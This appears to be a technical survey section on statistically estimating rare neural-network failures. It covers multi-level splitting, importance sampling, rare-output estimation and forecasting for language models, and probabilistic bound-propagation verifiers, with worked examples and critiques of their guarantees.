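| Prompt distribution | What the 1% limit covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt, repeated | Random variation in the model's answers to that prompt | Any other wording |
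| Random draws from a fixed list of questions | The average failure rate over the list | A single question that always fails, if the list has 100 or more |
| Random rewordings of one question by a program | The rewordings, in the proportions the program produces | Wordings the program rarely or never produces |
| Independent draws from recorded user prompts | Users like those in the records | New kinds of users and later changes in their behaviour |

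VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark is an example of the third kind of source. Its proposers altered characters and words in questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human, and had Vicuna, a language model, rephrase the questions. They used the variants to define regions for exact verification of a small classifier that could screen a chatbot's inputs. A tester could generate random prompts for the chatbot itself in the same way.

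It is also easy to choose prompts that aren't independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions make 300 prompts, but a model that fails on a question's topic may fail on all ten versions. If the certificate concerns questions in general, the tester should draw a new question for every prompt.

Grading errors also affect the limit. If an automated grader misses one in five unacceptable responses, a 1% limit on the detected failure rate allows a true failure rate of up to 1.25%. Someone who searches for prompts that make the model fail does not draw from any of these distributions, so none of the four certificates limits how often that person will succeed.

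## Estimating very rare failures with multi-level splitting

Direct sampling would take almost seven years to bound a failure probability at one in a billion on the 152-layer classifier. Multi-level splitting can estimate such a probability with far fewer runs of the network by expressing it as a product of larger probabilities. Suppose that one random input in ten has a violation score above some low level, one in ten of those scores above a higher level, and so on. Nine such steps multiply to one in a billion, but the tester only has to measure probabilities of one in ten.

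*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the method to 1950s studies of particles and polymer molecules. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks and added a stopping rule, because the search would otherwise never end if a network had no violations.

### The algorithm

The tester chooses the number of samples N, a quantile ρ such as 0.1, the number of moves M per round, and a floor P_min. Adaptive multi-level splitting then works as follows:

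1. Draw N independent inputs from the input distribution and set the running estimate to 1.
2. Compute s for every sample and sort the scores. Set the level L to the score that a fraction ρ of the samples reach, or to 0 if that score is above 0.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of samples with s ≥ L.
4. If the running estimate is now below P_min, stop and return zero.
5. Discard the samples below L and draw N new ones at random, with replacement, from those that remain.
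6. Move each sample M times at random without letting its score fall below L.
7. If L = 0, return the running estimate and the samples, which are all violations. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 5 produces many copies of the same inputs, so step 6 makes the sample varied again using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random nearby point and either moves there or stays put. When the input distribution is uniform and steps in opposite directions are equally likely, the algorithm accepts a point if it lies in the perturbation set and its score is at least L. Under other distributions, it accepts a less probable point only some of the time. After enough moves, a sample's position no longer depends on where it started.

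During the run, Webb and colleagues halve a sample's step length if fewer than 23.4% of its proposals are accepted and otherwise increase it by 2%.

### Four rounds on the example network

The network with c = 1.9996 has a violation probability of 0.00010001 under uniform inputs. The area formula for this network also gives the probability of reaching any level L between 1 − c and 0, which is (t + t²/4)/4 with t = 2 − c − L. Setting this probability to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and solving for L gives the first three levels that a very large sample would produce at ρ = 0.1. The region above each level is a vertical strip along the right-hand side of the square, with two small triangles beside it.

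| Round | Level L | Strip begins at x₁ = | Fraction reaching L | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.366 | 0.817 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.039 | 0.980 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.004 | 0.998 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9998 | 0.10001 | 0.00010001 |

In a real run the levels vary with the sample. About half the time, the fourth quantile would fall slightly below zero, and there would be a fifth round with a fraction close to 1.

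The moves in step 6 can be slow even on this small network. After round 3, the strip is 0.002 wide and 2 high. A long step usually leaves the strip, so the step length shrinks to a few thousandths, and 1,000 moves take a typical sample only about 0.04 along the strip. This does little harm here because s hardly depends on x₂. On a network where s depended strongly on x₂, the copies made in step 5 would stay bunched together and the next fraction would be less reliable.

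### When splitting costs less than direct sampling

Each round evaluates the network N·M times, so K rounds take about N·M·K evaluations. To compare this with direct sampling, we also need each method's accuracy. Cérou and Guyader give the squared relative standard error of an estimate from n direct samples as (1 − p)/(np), where p is the violation probability. For splitting, it would be about K(1 − ρ)/(ρN) if every round had N independent samples. They also prove that, as N grows, splitting with adaptive levels becomes as precise as splitting with optimally placed fixed levels. The table applies both formulas with N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1.

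| Violation probability | Rounds K | Evaluations for splitting | Relative standard error | Direct samples for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 20 million | 4.2% | 55,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 40 million | 6.0% | 2.8 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 60 million | 7.3% | 185 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 90 million | 9.0% | 123 billion |

For the example network, splitting takes about 14 times as much computation as direct sampling. Splitting takes less computation than direct sampling once the violation probability falls below roughly four in a million. This threshold depends on M, the number of moves per sample, and would be near one in a thousand if ten moves were enough.

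A graphics processor can evaluate many samples at once, but multi-level splitting has to run its rounds, and the moves within each round, one after another. Nine rounds of 1,000 moves require 9,000 consecutive runs of the network however many processors the tester has, whereas direct samples could all run at the same time.

### Tests against known answers

Webb and colleagues first used COLLISIONDETECTION, a benchmark built around a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers can handle the network, so it is known that exactly 172 of the benchmark's 500 properties can be violated. With N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, splitting found violations of all 172. Direct sampling with 10 billion inputs found none for the 8 properties whose violations are rarest. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with direct sampling.

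Splitting also returned zero for all 328 properties that hold, but this is weak evidence, because no sampler can find a violation that does not exist. The difference in running time partly reflects the decision by Webb and colleagues to give direct sampling 10 billion inputs for every property, including those that fail often. At a violation probability of 0.01, 55,000 direct samples would have matched the accuracy of splitting.

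On the same benchmark, changing N from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference. A larger quantile ρ should reduce the variance in theory, but ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5 introduced a bias for the rarer failures. M also mattered much more at those values than at ρ = 0.1.

The image experiments used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with uniform noise within an L∞ ball. The estimated violation probability fell smoothly as the radius shrank. On MNIST, 250 moves per round gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values per image, needed up to 2,000. Each estimate took a few minutes, compared with twenty minutes for 5 billion direct samples.

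The largest network was a DenseNet, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Webb and colleagues set N = 300 because only 300 samples fitted in memory at once. Each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while 5 million direct samples took about an hour. The two methods agreed at the radii where direct sampling found enough violations to compare. With 5 million samples, direct sampling cannot check probabilities much below one in a million. At smaller radii, they could only compare splitting estimates made with different values of M, and these converged as M increased.

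### The comparison with Wong and Kolter's certificates

Wong and Kolter published a training method in 2018 that makes networks easier to certify. It computes a region that contains every output the network can produce on a perturbation set, and trains the network to perform well even at the worst point of that region. The method certifies an image if this region contains no violation. It is sound but incomplete, so an image it fails to certify may still be robust.

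Webb and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST normally, then for 100 more passes with this robust training method, aiming at an L∞ radius of 0.1. During training, they estimated violation probabilities for 50 test images at three radii. At 0.1, most images already had negligible violation probabilities before the robust training. At 0.2, the robust training helped. At 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 passes, so training for small perturbations did not protect the network against these larger ones.

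Together, the two methods give lower and upper bounds on the share of robust images. Every certified image is robust, so the share of certified images is a lower bound. An image for which splitting finds a violation is not robust, so the share of images without a found violation is an upper bound. If 30 of the 50 images had certificates and splitting found violations for 10 others, between 60% and 80% of the images would be robust. Poor sampling can only miss violations, so it may loosen the upper bound but cannot invalidate it.

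Wong and Kolter's calculation ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 before pass 32, but splitting did not. Webb and colleagues add that lowering P_min makes their upper bound as tight as desired, which is true only if the samples can reach the violations.

### Why a result of zero is not an upper limit

In this experiment P_min was exp(−250), about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Such a small number is less strange for images than it appears, because in 784 dimensions a cube whose edges are 73% as long as those of the perturbation set fills only about this fraction of its volume. A method for images therefore has to handle extremely small probabilities. The algorithm returns zero when its own estimate falls below P_min before any sample reaches a violation, so the true probability may still be above P_min.

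A function with a single input can illustrate the difference. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let

s(x) = max(−0.1 − |x − 0.3|, 1 − 2,000,000·|x − 0.8|).

The first term is a broad peak around x = 0.3 that never rises above −0.1, so it causes no violations. The second is a narrow spike at x = 0.8, where s ≥ 0 on an interval of width 10⁻⁶, so the violation probability is 10⁻⁶.

With N = 10,000, the initial samples all miss the spike about 99% of the time. The best tenth of the samples then lie within 0.05 of the broad peak, and the first level is about −0.15. The next levels are −0.105 and −0.1005, and later ones approach −0.1 without passing it. No step shorter than 0.4 can move a sample from the peak to the spike. With P_min = 10⁻⁹, the algorithm returns zero in its tenth round, although the true probability is a thousand times P_min.

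At 1,000 moves per sample, this run would use about 90 million evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would have included about 90 violations. If the 10,000 direct samples in the first round contain no violations, they alone support the binomial upper limit of 0.0003 at 95% confidence. The later rounds do not improve this limit unless the tester can show that the moves explore the whole region above each level. For the DenseNet runs with N = 300, a first round with no violations would support a limit of only about 1%.

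Repeating the run does not reliably expose the error either. Webb and colleagues report very little spread in their estimates over 30 runs, but in the example with the spike, there is about a 70% chance that all 30 runs would return zero. They also increased M until the estimate settled. This can detect samples that move too slowly within a region, but not a separate peak that no sample has visited.

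Real networks may well have scores of this shape, because the pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues described could be such spikes. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss counterexamples that occupy a region with probability below P_min, but when the score has a spike, the method can also miss much more probable ones.

### What the theory guarantees

Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate is unbiased under two idealised conditions, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true probability. The conditions are that step 6 produces perfect samples from the region above each level, and that the scores have a continuous distribution, so that no single score has a positive probability.

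The example network breaks the second condition, because s equals −c throughout the quarter of the square where both units are zero. At ρ = 0.1 this causes no problem, because the first level lies well above −c. But at ρ = 0.8 the first level would be exactly −c. Every sample would reach it and the running estimate would stay at 1, so the algorithm would repeat the same round forever.

An unbiased estimate can also be wrong in almost every run. In the spike example, about one run in a hundred has one of its 10,000 initial samples on the spike and returns an estimate near 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The other runs return zero. The average over many runs is close to the true value of 10⁻⁶, but the tester usually sees only one run.

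Unbiasedness alone gives a lower bound on p, but a certificate needs an upper bound. An estimate that is never negative and averages p can exceed 20p in at most 5% of runs, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at least a twentieth of the estimate.

Perfect sampling would give an upper limit on p. In a variant that discards and replaces only the lowest-scoring sample in each round, the number of removals before every sample is a violation follows a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p), provided the samples are independent and the scores are continuous. For the network with c = 1.9996 and N = 1,000, the mean is about 9,210 and the standard deviation is 96, so a run determines p to within about 20% at 95% confidence. A run that reached exp(−250) without a violation would support an upper limit of about exp(−249). The only difficulty is therefore getting the moves to produce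 good samples.

Cérou and Guyader prove, without assuming independent samples, that the adaptive splitting estimate converges to the true probability as N grows and that its errors approach a normal distribution. These results apply in the limit of large N, so they do not establish whether 300 or 10,000 samples are enough for a particular network. In the spike example, hitting the spike in almost every run would take several million samples.

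Tit, Furon and Rousset continued in this direction with *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021), which considers random corruption. Webb and colleagues suggested replacing the random moves with moves guided by gradients, and researchers have since applied this idea to language models.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Rare failures matter for language models because people use these models so often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

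Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They fed random strings to transformers with one, two and four layers and asked how often the model would rank a particular token (a word or a fragment of a word) as the most likely to come next. The strings came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. They ran about 4.3 billion strings from each distribution to measure the true probabilities, then selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could call the model only 65,536 times, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

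Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. In the example network with c = 1.9996, every violation has x₁ of at least 0.9996. If the tester draws x₁ only between 0.9996 and 1, about half the samples are violations. This strip makes up 0.0002 of the square, so the estimated failure probability is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001. A hundred samples give a relative standard error of 10%, while direct sampling would need a million to achieve the same error.

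But the tester must know where the failures are. Someone who sampled only the upper half of the strip would get an estimate of 0.00005 and no sign that half the violations were missing. Cérou and Guyader note that importance sampling can do even worse than direct sampling when a rare event has two or more most likely forms. A neural network can have very many such forms, and *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes their number as "huge" for a digit classifier with only 40 ReLUs.

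Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that do not need to find a failure. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal values (activations) just before the output layer. It splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method treats the two parts as independent, although its construction only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

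They illustrate the appeal of such methods with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by QLD. This ranking depends partly on how they scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, which made the error measure infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a tester who needed an estimate would not have.

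### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with an error measure that stays finite at zero and added a version of multi-level splitting. Because text is made of separate tokens, a sample cannot move between strings in small steps as it can between images. They instead move the activations just before the output layer. The violation score is the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens.

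To move samples, the method needs a probability distribution for the activations. Parulekar and Liu fit one with heavier tails than a normal distribution to activations from real strings. The gradient of the fitted distribution steers the moves towards typical activations, while the rising levels push the samples towards the target token. In tuning tests, random moves gave about twice the error of gradient-guided moves, even with twice as many steps.

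When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted far more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone who fears missing a dangerous failure could reasonably prefer QLD, even though its estimates are less accurate on average. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

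The known answers are themselves uncertain at the lowest probabilities. When the probability is 10⁻⁹, the target token occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion strings, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

Moving activations also loses an advantage of splitting on images, where every violation found is a real input that anyone can check. The activations the sampler finds may not correspond to any text. Some of the largest underestimates arose because the fitted distribution did not match the tails of the real one. Parulekar and Liu conclude that their method is "not a formal safety-certification method". They tested it only on models with up to four layers.

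### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

A deployed model's answers to the same prompt vary, so one prompt can lead to a harmful response once in a million attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often this happens. The method alters the model's activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, samples from this unsafe version, and reweights the responses to match the original model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a broader framework for estimating how often rare responses occur and examining what they have in common.

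Liu, Didier and colleagues split the responses while the model is still writing them. Suppose the model starts 1,000 responses to the same prompt, each with a weight of 0.001. After a few words, 990 look harmless and 10 look risky. The method continues with 500 copies from each group. The harmless copies share a total weight of 0.99, so each has a weight of 0.00198. The risky copies share the remaining 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 risky copies and no harmless ones end in a failure, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. Sampling 1,000 responses directly would produce about one such failure.

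This method avoids Metropolis-Hastings moves because the model generates a new random continuation for each copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues use the model's activations to judge which beginnings seem likely to lead to a failure. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the responses, though poor grouping makes it vary more from run to run. If a failure usually starts with harmless-looking words, most runs could still miss it and return zero, as in the spike example.

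### Rare prompts and forecasts for deployment

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts. Its tool, RARETRAP, draws a list of normally distributed numbers and uses a second language model to convert it into a string of tokens. Small changes to the numbers produce new prompts, so the Metropolis-Hastings moves work again. The tool needs only the tested model's responses, so it can examine commercial models whose internals are secret.

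They measured how often ten open-weight models produced extremely long or repetitive responses, and how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long ones. Some estimates used as few as 200 evaluations. If these consisted of two rounds of 100 at a quantile of 0.1, even perfect sampling would leave a relative standard error of about 42%. Response length is also a whole number, so many prompts can have the same score, which violates the continuity condition.

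The probabilities depend on which second language model is used, because each model produces a different distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

Developers also want to know how a model tested on a thousand prompts will behave on a hundred thousand in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability q, the probability that a random response shows the unwanted behaviour. They assume that −ln q for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

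Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has q = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has q = 10⁻⁴. The values of −ln q are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln q by two thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have q of about 0.017 and produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

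They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate without sampling. From tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

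The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The experiment satisfied this assumption, but 34% of the forecasts were still too low, so they were not reliable upper limits on the risk.

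## Combining bound propagation with probability

A random sample can miss a cluster of violations. Bound propagation covers every input in a region, but on its own it only shows whether the region is safe. Several methods combine bound propagation with probability. They divide the input space into regions, use bound propagation to sort these into safe, violating and undecided, and add up the probabilities in each group. If they calculate those probabilities exactly, the resulting limits on the violation probability are proven and hold without a confidence level.

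### Adding up the regions

The violation probability is at least the total probability of the regions in which every input violates the property. It is at most that total plus the probability of the undecided regions. The regions may share edges but must not overlap.

Take the example network with c = 1.8 and uniform inputs, whose true violation probability is 0.0525. On the half of the square with x₁ ≤ 0, the inputs to both ReLUs lie between −2 and 1, so the upper edge of the triangle relaxation is h ≤ (a + 2)/3. Adding the edges for both units gives

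h₁ + h₂ ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3.

This is below 1.8, so the whole half is safe. Interval bounds would give 2 and leave it undecided.

Both units are active throughout the cell with x₁ between 0.95 and 1 and x₂ between −0.9 and 0.9. There, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ is at least 1.9, so every point violates the property. The cell's area is 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09, or 0.0225 of the square's area. The violation probability is therefore between 0.0225 and 0.5.

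Further splitting narrows this range:

| Regions decided at this step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: x₁ ≤ 0. Violating: x₁ from 0.95 to 1, x₂ from −0.9 to 0.9 | 0.0225 | 0.5 |
| Safe: three strips, with x₁ from 0 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| Safe: x₁ from 0.7 to 0.89, x₂ from −0.7 to 0.7. Violating: x₁ from 0.9 to 0.95, x₂ from −0.9 to 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.0835 |
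| Violating: the two corners where x₁ and \|x₂\| are both at least 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0835 |

The remaining violations form two small triangles beside the lines x₁ + |x₂| = 1.8. No finite number of boxes fills a triangle exactly, so the lower limit can approach 0.0525 but never reach it.

Most boxes that stay undecided straddle the boundary between safe and violating inputs. If the boundary runs across a square of side 2, about 20 squares of side 0.1 cover it. With n inputs, covering the boundary takes about 20ⁿ⁻¹ cubes, which is 160,000 for five inputs and more than 10¹⁰¹⁸ for 784. Halving the side of the cubes halves the undecided probability but multiplies their number by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

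### PROVEN: one pair of linear bounds

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoids splitting. Bound propagation produces two linear functions, one never below the violation score and one never above it. PROVEN calculates the probability that each function is positive when the input is random, whereas an ordinary verifier keeps only the largest value of the upper function.

On the whole square, the relaxation gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. For c = 1.8 this means s ≤ x₁ + 0.2, so a violation requires x₁ ≥ −0.2, which has probability 0.6. Each unit is also at least as large as its input, so s ≥ 2x₁ − 1.8, and every point with x₁ ≥ 0.9 is a violation, which has probability 0.05. A single pass therefore bounds the violation probability between 0.05 and 0.6.

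The same calculation for c = 2.5 gives an upper limit of 0.25, although that network has no violations. PROVEN cannot improve this limit, so it is sound but incomplete.

Weng and colleagues derive formulas for Gaussian noise and for independent bounded noise, and evaluating them adds almost no time to bound propagation. PROVEN certified radii up to 78.9% larger than those of a worst-case certificate on small networks and 32.8% larger on large ones. The paper describes these results as having a "confidence level of 99.99%". In the terms used here, this is a violation probability of at most 0.0001, because the figure describes the random noise and the method draws no samples.

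The gain comes from the independence of the noise, which makes it unlikely that every pixel shifts in the harmful direction at once, as in the worst case. Suppose the upper function gives equal weight to 784 pixels, each with independent uniform noise. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sums of independent variables, their combined effect exceeds about 15% of the worst case with probability at most 0.0001. If the linear function stayed the same, the certified radius could be about six and a half times larger. But a larger perturbation set makes more units unstable and loosens the linear functions, which probably explains why the reported gains are much smaller.

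### Splitting inputs or splitting units

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) extended branch and bound to probabilities. Its verifier splits the input space, as in the table above. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the ReLUs instead, so each region fixes some units as active or inactive.

The example network has two units and therefore four regions. The score is linear in each:

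- Where both units are active, s = 2x₁ − 1.8, and the violations have probability 0.0475.
- Where only the first is active, s = x₁ + x₂ − 1.8, and the violations have probability 0.0025.
- Where only the second is active, s = x₁ − x₂ − 1.8, and the violations again have probability 0.0025.
- Where both are inactive, s = −1.8, and there are no violations.

The total is exactly 0.0525. A ReLU network has finitely many such regions, so BaB-prob can decide whether the violation probability is below any threshold, given the probability of each region. Splitting into boxes settles this for every threshold except, in some cases, one equal to the true probability. In the example, the splitting could continue forever without determining whether the probability is at most 0.0525.

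The disadvantage of splitting on units is that the probabilities of the resulting regions are harder to calculate. For independent inputs, the probability of a box is the product of one probability per input. But the regions in BaB-prob have slanted sides, so calculating their probabilities exactly takes a long time when there are hundreds of inputs.

### Where the sampling returns

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete, assuming exact region probabilities. In their experiments, they estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples. The tool as tested can therefore output "true" for a false statement, so its results should be reported with a confidence level.

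BaB-prob's target confidence is 99.99%. To conclude from a single region that the network is safe with probability at least 0.95, the confidence formula requires an estimate of about 0.953. The formula uses estimated variances in place of the true ones. It also assumes one planned test, whereas BaB-prob checks its estimates after every split and continues until they pass, much like repeating a test until it gives the desired result. More than 99.5% of the solved cases reached the target confidence by this formula, and the rest were still counted as solved.

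Direct sampling could answer the same question more simply. BaB-prob's lower limit counts a sampled input as safe only if a linear bound guarantees that the network handles it correctly. Running the network on the same 100,000 inputs would find at least as many safe ones, and so support at least as strong a claim, without any bound propagation. Wang and Tsiotras use a sampling tool for the reference answers on their smallest networks. Bound propagation has an advantage here only when the region probabilities are exact, because the result is then a proof.

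### What the three methods solved

Wang and Tsiotras compared the three methods with a limit of 120 seconds per instance. The task in each instance is to determine whether the network meets a requirement with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise. The table shows the percentage of instances solved and the average time. BaB-prob has two rules for choosing which unit to split, and the table uses the better one.

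| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (VNN-COMP) | 4 | 20% (0.03 s) | 100% (0.08 s) | 95% (21 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% (0.03 s) | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |
| safeNLP | 30 | 35% (0.01 s) | 42% (74 s) | 99.8% (1 s) |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% (0.02 s) | 33% (80 s) | 100% (0.25 s) |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% (0.05 s) | 7% (112 s) | 57% (65 s) |
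| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% (0.05 s) | 0% (120 s) | 33% (85 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% (0.17 s) | 7% (112 s) | 57% (57 s) |

In the table, the method of Boetius and colleagues does best on the two benchmarks with four or five inputs and solves few or no instances in the two rows with 3,072. It solved more, between 37% and 90%, on CIFAR-10 networks that also have 3,072 inputs but no convolutional layers. PROVEN, which does no splitting, solved even more instances on each of these networks, so many of them probably needed few boxes. Wang and Tsiotras wrote their own version of PROVEN because its code was not public.

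A solved MNIST or CIFAR-10 instance is weaker than a full robustness certificate because it compares the correct label with only one randomly chosen wrong label. Covering all nine wrong labels would require adding nine upper bounds on the violation probability. All three methods also require bounded inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras truncate the Gaussian noise to a region that contains 99.7% of its probability. Extending a result to the full Gaussian distribution therefore means adding 0.003 to the bound on the violation probability. This matters little at a threshold of 0.95, but it would make it impossible to certify violation probabilities below 0.003.

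### Choosing better boxes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use only boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, and try to create fewer unnecessary ones. Their inputs are Gaussian, so they can compute the probability of each box with the error function, a standard function for normal probabilities.

At each step, their tool takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on random points inside it. If it finds both safe and violating points, it mostly keeps those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and violating outputs. It then fits a regression tree, which predicts the output by splitting on one input at a time. These splits divide the box into smaller ones, and the tool uses bound propagation to try to prove each one safe or violating.

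The samples affect only where the tool cuts, so an unlucky sample wastes time but cannot make the limits wrong. The result therefore needs no confidence level. The tool starts from a box containing more than 99.999% of the probability and treats everything outside it as undecided, which keeps the limits valid for the full Gaussian distribution.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested their tool on nine ACAS Xu networks, using a property that forbids the advice "clear of conflict". For one network, the tool placed the violation probability between 0 and 0.0153 in 47 seconds. Across all nine, it took 47 to 386 seconds and left a probability of 0.015 to 0.076 undecided. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through ReLU networks, took 145 to 747 seconds and left 0.046 to 0.120 undecided. ProbStar's undecided probability was four times as large as the newer tool's on the network Li, Chen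 and colleagues had used to tune their settings, and 1.1 to 2.6 times as large on the other eight.

Basic branch and bound, which cuts each box in half along its longest side, ran for more than two hours on each of these networks without finishing. Boetius and colleagues' method solved 92% of the ACAS Xu problems within two minutes, but there the verifier could stop once it had determined whether the probability was above or below 0.95. In this test it had to continue until no undecided box had a probability above 0.00001.

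Even under that rule, the probabilities of many small boxes add up. An undecided probability of 0.076 means that at least 7,600 boxes remained. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the tool stopped at boxes with a probability of 0.001 and left a total probability of between 0.079 and 0.65 undecided. In the worst case, the violation probability is therefore known only to within 0.65, which is of little use. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in the number of boxes as inputs are added is still a problem for their method.

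| Method | Input distribution | Regions | Decides every threshold? | Region probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVEN | Gaussian or independent bounded noise | None | No | Formula |
| Boetius and colleagues | Bounded | Boxes | Yes, except possibly the exact true value | Calculated |
| BaB-prob | Bounded | Active and inactive units | Yes for ReLU networks, with exact probabilities | Sampled in the experiments |
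| Hull generation | Gaussian | Boxes | Narrows the range to any chosen width | Formula |

### Sampled limits inside the network

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) instead uses samples to check whether the perturbation set contains a violation. Linear relaxation needs a lower and an upper limit on the input to each ReLU, and the usual limits become looser from layer to layer. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs and uses the smallest and largest values observed at each unit as these limits.

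Suppose we add a third unit, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), to the example network. Interval bounds place its input between −1 and 3, while the true range is −1 to 1. The largest value in 10,000 random samples would be about 0.9996, so the sampled limits are almost exact, and using them makes the triangle relaxation much tighter.

But sampled limits are never wider than the true range, so they can exclude values that occur. If the third unit were ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.9996), it would be active on only about 0.0001 of the square. A sample of 10,000 points misses that region 37% of the time. The unit then appears always inactive, and PT-LiRPA would replace it with zero. If a violation depended on that unit, the method could produce a false proof.

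### What PT-LiRPA's probability covers

Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees. The first uses tolerance limits to show that, with confidence ψ, the linear bounds hold for at least a fraction R of inputs drawn uniformly from the perturbation set. If those bounds show no violation, the violation probability is at most 1 − R, whereas ordinary bound propagation would prove that no violation exists.

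This guarantee is expensive because all m units share the permitted error. Each unit needs

ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples. For 2,048 units, R = 0.999 and 99% confidence, this comes to about 25 million samples per unit. Running the network directly on 4,603 random inputs without a violation would support the same limit.

The second guarantee is meant to cover every input in the perturbation set. The method uses extreme value theory to widen each sampled range by a margin that depends on the gap between its two most extreme values. If each limit fails with probability at most p, all the limits are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This probability is over the random draw of samples. If all the limits are correct, the certificate holds for every input in the set.

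However, the theory behind the margin holds only as the number of samples grows without limit, and only if the values near the extreme follow a regular pattern. In Marzari and colleagues' example, with 10,000 samples from a two-input network, the widened output range ended at 18.83, although the true maximum was 18.89. The error would usually be much larger for the function with a narrow spike from the discussion of multi-level splitting. A sample of 350,000 misses the spike about 70% of the time. When it does, the margin is about 0.0003, and the method would conclude that the score never exceeds −0.0997, although its true maximum is 1.

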